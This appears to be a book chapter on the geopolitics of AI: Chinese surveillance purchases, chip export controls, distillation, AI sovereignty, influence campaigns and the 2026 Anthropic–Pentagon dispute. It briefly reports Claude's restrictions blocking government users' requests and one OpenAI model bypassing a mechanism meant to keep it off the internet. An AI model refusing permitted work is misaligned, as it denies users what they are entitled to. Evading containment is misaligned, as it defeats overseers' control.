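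Beraja and his co-authors tracked unrest and facial recognition purchases each quarter in every prefecture, an administrative area that usually contains a city and its surroundings. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Police who bought the AI also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after the purchase, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This change in hiring suggests that police used the systems regularly, which the contracts alone don't show.

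Protests and police purchases might rise together because a fast-growing city has both more protests and richer police. To rule this out, Beraja and his co-authors used the weather, which affects whether people gather but should not affect what the police buy. An algorithm picked the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest, such as thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted this way raised police purchases by about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The weather predicts local unrest poorly without data on protests elsewhere, so the method relies partly on national waves of protest, which might affect police spending in other ways.

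### Whether the purchases reduced protest

Police buy more AI where there is more unrest, so comparing protest levels in places with and without AI would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours protest increased protests less where the police already had more AI.

When the weather became one standard deviation more favorable to protest, unrest rose by 0.92 standard deviations in prefectures with an average stock of police AI, and by 0.69, a quarter less, in those with a stock one standard deviation larger. AI combined with cameras cut the effect of the weather by more than half, while cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that capable local governments simply buy more AI and also have less unrest.

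Facial recognition is estimated to have made protest a quarter less sensitive to the weather, which is not the same as cutting protest by a quarter. In average weather, the same increase in police AI was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. The true reduction could be larger, because places with more unrest buy more AI, which would hide some of the effect. The estimate of a quarter is also rather imprecise, and is statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only two of the four versions. The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that purchases reduce unrest.

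The design leaves several other explanations open:

- The weather is random, but the stock of AI is not. Police who bought more AI may also have recruited informants or made more arrests.
- The records of unrest come from the news. If police with better AI also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the AI would look more effective than it was. Beraja and his co-authors reply that Chinese censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for more and less sensitive events.
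- Nobody observed why the police signed a contract. A system bought after a protest may mainly catch thieves.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) reports a similar pattern for an older technology, comparing Chinese counties before and after they gained digital surveillance systems. Afterwards, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. This fits the theory that a government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content.

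### What the suppliers gained

Police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Beraja and colleagues looked at each company's first public security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years the company produced about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of 49 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that police video gave the companies data for training their algorithms.

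Because winning a contract might only reflect good political connections, the study compared these companies with others that had won contracts from hospitals, schools and similar bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The police suppliers still produced about 10 more products, but the difference fell to 4 after controlling for the size of the company and the contract. They were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large difference because only about 1 percent of such suppliers exported. The police may still have picked companies that were about to grow, although the companies' output had not been rising unusually fast before they won the contracts.

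Protests can therefore lead to contracts, which improve the technology that the government uses against later protests. This does not require competition with other countries. In the inequality *B* + *R* > *C*, unrest raises *B*, because a government can use facial recognition against protesters whether or not any rival has it. The purchases also fit the inference from the political replacement effect that rulers who fear removal will want surveillance most.

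### Exports, and the comparison with democracies

Testing whether autocracy matters requires comparing countries, since every prefecture in China has the same regime. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues therefore collected data on 1,636 international surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021. In their table of the 100 largest economies, China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

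| | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 48 | 52 |
| Average import deals per country | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Of these, from China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Of these, from the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies imported more than twice as much, which suggests that money matters more than regime type. The paper's abstract describes autocracies and weak democracies as more likely to import surveillance AI, but this is true only relative to their imports of other advanced technologies, such as robots. Among countries with similar economies and at similar distances from the seller, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import those other technologies from a given country, but only 0.5 points less likely to import surveillance AI.

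Steven Feldstein found a similar pattern in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), the Carnegie Endowment report that was the starting point for the trade data. He counted AI surveillance in use in 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies.

Regime type better explains where and when governments buy surveillance AI. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell it to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American sales showed no such bias. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, that country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China that year. Mature democracies did not react to unrest in this way.

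Regime type probably also affects how governments use the systems, but trade data don't record use. European Union law, for example, forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The data also leave out systems that countries make for themselves, and American companies may not disclose sales to autocrats. The comparison between China and other exporters gives similar results when the American deals are excluded.

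Whether imports entrench autocrats is less clear. Elections became less fair in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues do not attribute this to the AI. A ruler tightening control may rig an election and buy cameras at the same time. Purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain. Of 21 undemocratic countries that imported a lot of Chinese AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

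### How sellers gain leverage

Exports can also give the seller power over the buyer. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described two ways this happens. A state that controls a central point in a network can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

A buyer is harder to cut off if it has other suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to compare concentration, as of July 2026, in the markets that AI depends on. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

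| Input | Largest share | Index | What a cut-off would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one developer) | 1,150 | Access to hosted models, at once |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | Work on rented computers, at once |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 4,174 | New AI chips |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 | New AI chips |
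| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | About 10,000 | New chip factories |
| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 | Components that need the metal |

A state that controls a physical input gains leverage by withholding it, because raising the price achieves little. If gallium makes up 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds only 0.1 percent to that cost, but a factory with no gallium cannot make the chip. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. In November 2025, during a trade truce, it suspended the ban for a year.

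Leverage may not last even when the score is high. Gallium is a by-product of making aluminium, and Akimitsu points out that China dominates because of its refineries, not its geology. Other countries could build refineries too, and a ban gives them a reason to, but ASML would be much harder to replace.

The low score for models is less reliable because it is based on data from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between models. This data excludes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. The index also doesn't measure the leverage that model and cloud suppliers get from information about their customers. A company that hosts a model can see who uses it and often what they ask, whereas a company that sells gallium learns very little about its customers.

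### American chip controls

The United States uses both kinds of leverage against China, though not consistently. It moved in both directions during 2026:

- In January it loosened the rules for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Officials had previously been expected to refuse licences for China, but would now consider each case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Sellers had to show that American customers had enough chips and that they knew who would use the exported ones.
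- In May the Commerce Department confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips wherever they are, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.
- In November it turned to rented computers. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which meant that no chip had to enter China.

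The new rule took effect on November 19. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers must also identify their end users (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press, 2026). The United States can therefore monitor these data centres as well as deny them advanced chips.

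The rule also affects countries that are not its main target. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because the chips might be diverted from there to China. Morrison Foerster notes an exemption for qualifying companies with American headquarters, so an American cloud company may be able to build in Malaysia with less delay than a Malaysian competitor. That advantage would strengthen companies that already dominate the market.

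Unnamed sources told The Business Times (2026) that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. This forecast comes from people with an interest in the rule, and it is too early to measure the effect. Controls also encourage China to find substitutes, which may make each later use of controls less effective. DeepSeek said in December that chips from the Chinese company Huawei already handle much of the traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode.

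### Selling American AI and giving away Chinese AI

The American government restricts sales to China but wants other countries to depend on American AI. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support groups of companies that sell chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad as a package. One stated purpose of the order was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November chip rule, repeated the commitment to spread American technology worldwide.

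These aims conflict because buyers become less willing to depend on a seller the more often it uses its leverage. A country that sees the United States restrict chip exports to Malaysia and Brazil has reason to wonder whether it will face restrictions too.

Chinese developers have released open-weight models, which accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, compared with 33 percent for all American models, according to Akimitsu. These figures cover one platform at one time, and its users are mostly programmers who can switch models easily, so China's share of all AI use is probably much smaller.

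Open-weight models also give China less leverage than their popularity suggests. A user who has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the Chinese government decides, and the developer cannot see what the user asks it. If an American company hosts the model, the Chinese developer may receive neither money nor data.

China still gains some influence from releasing open-weight models. Programmers build products around them, and their answers about Taiwan or the Communist Party may follow official views. Chinese developers could also stop releasing new versions, which would gradually leave users with outdated models. But the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed one, so users of American models have an alternative. Chinese releases may therefore do more to weaken American leverage than to create Chinese leverage.

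### The dispute over distillation

Customers can also use their access to a model to build a competing one. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer still needs computing power and skill, but it can copy abilities that the stronger model's maker spent far more to create.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. The technique is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competitors. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as standard practice, according to Reuters (2026).

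The two sides disagree mainly about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American officials have a motive to stress distillation, since it would justify tighter controls, and people close to the developers have one to play it down.

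One test would be to block distillation and see whether Chinese models fall further behind. The November chip rule makes the result harder to interpret, because a shortage of computing power could also widen the gap. Researchers could look at abilities that require many examples from a stronger model but little computing power, since a ban on distillation should slow progress on those most.

American companies gain revenue and influence by selling access widely, but if distillation works well, they also help competitors catch up. Checking customers more closely reduces this risk but reminds foreign buyers that the seller can watch them.

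### Why other states want their own AI

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They propose measuring it partly by the share of a country's computing power that comes from sovereign sources. A country that controls 60 of the 100 units it uses would score 0.6 on this measure. They compare AI sovereignty with air power, because a country that only buys aircraft, or flies them from another country's airfield, may lose them when it needs them most.

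Paying more for domestic AI services is like buying insurance against being cut off from foreign ones, and its value depends on how much of the loss it would prevent. Suppose a government could rent AI services abroad for $100 million a year or provide them at home for $150 million, and being cut off would cost it $1 billion. If domestic capacity prevented the whole loss, it would be worth the extra $50 million when the chance of a cut-off exceeded 5 percent a year. If it prevented only half of the loss, because the country still needed foreign chips, the chance would have to exceed 10 percent.

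| Choice | Main cost | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribe to a foreign model | Fees | The supplier can withdraw the model and may see how it is used |
| Run an open-weight model on a foreign cloud | Fees for computing | The cloud company can stop the service |
| Run an open-weight model in a national data centre | Chips, electricity and staff | Replacement chips and new models |
| Train a national model | The same, plus researchers and much more computing | Replacement chips |
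| Make advanced chips at home | Tens of billions of dollars for factories | Foreign machines and minerals |

Governments have mostly chosen the third and fourth options. In 2024, India approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its national AI programme, less than 1 percent of what Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. In 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Swiss universities released an open model, Apertus, that year, but they trained it on Nvidia chips.

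Clancy and Naugle list limits other than money: chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. They argue that a country strong in one can still be held back by another. For example, a government that buys chips quickly may wait years for the power to run them. According to Akimitsu, a typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years to connect to the grid. Clancy and Naugle's model is qualitative, so it cannot be used to determine which shortage would matter most in a given country.

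A data centre at home is safe from a foreign company's decision to end a contract, but it gives enemies a new target. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's use of drones against data centres. Smaller states may get more security from having several suppliers and keeping a downloaded model in reserve than from trying to train a frontier model. Any one supplier would then find it harder to threaten them, though they would not be independent.

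### AI in Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

States also use AI to influence opinion in other countries directly. The Record reported that on October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns that combined ChatGPT with older methods.

The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranians' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

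These facts show how the operators used AI and, to some extent, how far their material spread, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. An official denial means that the government noticed a claim, and an article in an obscure outlet may have had very few readers. OpenAI also sees only what happens on its own service and has an interest in showing that it catches abuse.

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues gave more than 8,000 Americans either real foreign propaganda, articles on the same claims written by the older model GPT-3, or nothing to read. About 24 percent of those who read nothing agreed with the claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the real propaganda and 43 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. AI can therefore write propaganda that is about as persuasive as the human kind, at least just after people read it.

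Getting people to read propaganda is harder than producing it. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election and found that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures. Those users were mostly strong Republicans already, and the study found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. AI makes posts cheaper to write, but writing more of them does little good if nobody sees them. The Russian front organisation was probably more useful than the text, because it gave the claims a source that local people might trust.

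The operators of both campaigns also relied on a model hosted by OpenAI, an American company, which could study their requests and then close their accounts. Operators who ran an open-weight model on their own computers would avoid this and would not appear in OpenAI's reports.

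## Case study: the US government and AI companies in 2026

An AI company can try to limit how customers use its models, even when the customer is its own government. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, and the two had a public dispute in 2026. Much of the evidence comes from court records, chiefly the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, so it is more reliable than most public information about military AI.

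### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. While both limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

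In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and AI-enabled surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, records that an agency may lawfully buy from a data broker reveal far more once AI combines millions of them.

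Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the limits would have barely constrained the Pentagon, and the dispute was mainly about who decides how the military uses a product. The Pentagon's position has some merit, because voters cannot remove Amodei. But suppliers often say what their products are unfit for, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

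### From ultimatum to reversal

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits or declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

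Anthropic called these threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Those beliefs do conflict, but the threats were consistent as bargaining tactics, since either one would hurt Anthropic if it refused.

Amodei refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The blog post *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, by thezvi, quotes a New York Times report, based on unnamed people, that Emil Michael had been working on that deal while he negotiated with Anthropic.

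The campaign against Iran began the next day, and Central Command used Claude through Maven even though the Pentagon had just banned Claude.

On May 1 the department raised the number of frontier suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, which made it less dependent on any one company. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe this change and object that the department did not add enough staff, lawyers or testing facilities to evaluate the extra models.

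In mid-July the Air Force sent a letter telling many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by September 1 or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month, the contractors learned that they could disregard the letter for now. In the New York Times report *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, Sanger, Volz and colleagues (2026) treat the reversal as a sign of chaos in the government's AI policy. Legal caution may also have played a part, because a judge had suspended Hegseth's boycott in March.

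### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law from 2010 | A supply chain security law from 2018 |
| First ruling | Suspended the government's measures in March | Refused to suspend the exclusion in April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, September 25 |
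| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Evidence of a security risk | Almost none | "Ample support" |

The Pentagon's main justification in the California case was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that the company had become hostile in the press. However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down Claude once it is running on the department's systems. The government also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

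The Pentagon's better argument was that a supplier shapes a model's behaviour before delivering it. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Government lawyers told the California court that the department cannot evaluate such a large and opaque model the way it would evaluate hardware (Fortune's *Judge*, 2026).

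However, the California judge, Rita Lin, found that refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had involved Claude's ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix them. The Pentagon also tests each new version of Claude before using it. Tests can miss a refusal that nobody thought to check for, but this is true of every company's models, so it is a much better reason to have several suppliers than to single out one.

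Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on different grounds, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty would justify buying from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon may do, but not stopping a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

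Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its information systems, including those that contractors run for it. After the first round of rulings, MeriTalk reported that other agencies could still use Claude, and that contractors could still use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Lin's August ruling protects that access.

The administration was divided over Anthropic. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on the company despite remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

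On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

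### Why the NSA kept using Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to selected organisations for cyber defence. Two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was soon using it despite the ban (*Scoop*, 2026).

According to Sanger and colleagues, senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without Mythos. Current and former officials said the agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

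These reasons come from unnamed sources, who may have wanted to protect their access to the model. An unnamed source also told the Financial Times that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the agency, according to CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA*. The court record is better evidence of cooperation in general. It states that Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos and that Amodei discussed the model with senior White House officials in April.

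The NSA may have temporarily lost access to Mythos. Byoviral's *N.S.A. Lost Access to Powerful A.I. Model Amid Anthropic Dispute* (2026), an automated news digest, preserves a June New York Times headline reporting that the agency had lost access. By August, Sanger and colleagues were describing continued use.

Mythos would be valuable to the NSA even if no rival had anything like it, although the talk of disarmament suggests that rivalry kept the model in use. The NSA wants to find flaws in the networks it protects before attackers do, and to get into the networks of the foreign governments it spies on. *B* was therefore already large in the inequality *B* + *R* > *C*.

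The episode also suggests that a government depends on a supplier for particular abilities rather than for AI in general. The Pentagon could replace Claude for office work, and an unnamed official told Sanger and colleagues that it had recently begun using a new version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. But the Pentagon apparently had no equally good substitute for Mythos, so the ban did not hold for that model.

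This leverage is often temporary, since a competitor may release a similar model within months. It is also weaker than Michael's memorandum implied, because a supplier can withhold the next version of a model but cannot take back one that already runs on the government's own computers.

### Reviews of new models and the White House Accord

The government also tried to control models before their release. In early August, officials called in executives from the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The officials said the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to build biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The administration had earlier blocked foreigners, including some of the people who built Mythos, from using that model, and then restored their access.

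Sanger and colleagues report that the review exempts open models, including many Chinese ones. A senior executive, who feared angering the administration, told them this made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous. The exemption has a practical explanation, since the government can delay an American company's release but cannot recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. But the exemption limits what the review can achieve. If open models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months, blocking a dangerous ability in a closed model may gain only that much time.

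On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control:

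1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

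The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord mentions that laws might eventually follow, but it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

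Signing the accord required little of the companies. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that they already followed several of the recommended practices. The accord also does not limit the speed of development, so no company had to fear falling behind by signing. Deutscher adds that existing safeguards had not always worked. For example, one of OpenAI's models had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. Outside audits could still help if auditors published what they found.

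### Slowing down and competition law

Amodei is the industry's most prominent advocate of slower frontier development, according to Basu, and more than 1,300 AI workers have called for the country to slow down. People inside and outside the administration respond by asking about China, because they fear losing an American lead they estimate at roughly six months.

These calls have not obviously slowed the companies down. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent. This fits Gan's model, in which a lab that slows down alone loses ground and reduces the danger only a little. The companies would have to slow down together, which American competition law makes risky.

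The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If developers agreed to release their next models six months late, customers would pay for older products in the meantime, much as if a cartel had cut production. Customers who sue and win can collect three times their loss. If 10 million subscribers had each overpaid by $20, the companies would owe them $600 million.

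Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors may not restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is harmful.

Several kinds of cooperation are much safer legally. Each company may slow down on its own, and companies may jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all. They can usually share safety research or agree on testing methods. Public statements in favour of slowing down are weak evidence of an agreement unless a plaintiff can show that the companies coordinated. But the boundary between a safety standard and a joint delay is unclear, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to avoid the discussion entirely.

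Waiving antitrust law completely carries risks. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled without admitting it. AI companies could likewise present an agreement that protected their profits as a safety measure. A joint slowdown might also make it harder for others to overtake the leaders. Guidance from regulators would probably be enough for talks about testing, but a binding limit on the speed of development would be safer as a law that applied to every developer.

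### Who gained control over whom

The Pentagon gained control over its suppliers as a group. Hegseth's strategy requires every AI contract to permit any lawful use, and a company that objects now knows that others will take its place. This control comes partly from the increase in state pressure that Leung predicted and partly from competition between the companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, while both companies supplied the Pentagon.

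Anthropic kept its two limits, but they do not restrain a department that can use other models.

The government's strongest threat against Anthropic was to its business with other customers. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, whereas Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. If she had ruled otherwise, a defence secretary could have threatened almost any large American company in the same way.

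This outcome depended on independent courts, so it is a poor guide to countries without them. A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to win a similar case against the army. A single year is also too short to show whether the balance will last, since the appeal is still open and a different administration might want different terms.

The companies kept most of their control over the development of AI, as opposed to its military use. They can still decide how fast to work and, under the accord, which auditors to hire. The main exception is the government's review of new models.

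Citizens gained little from either arrangement because they cannot enforce a supplier's contract or a voluntary accord. Congress could change this by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. The phrase "any lawful use" would then exclude whatever Congress had prohibited, and no supplier could win a contract by offering to allow it.
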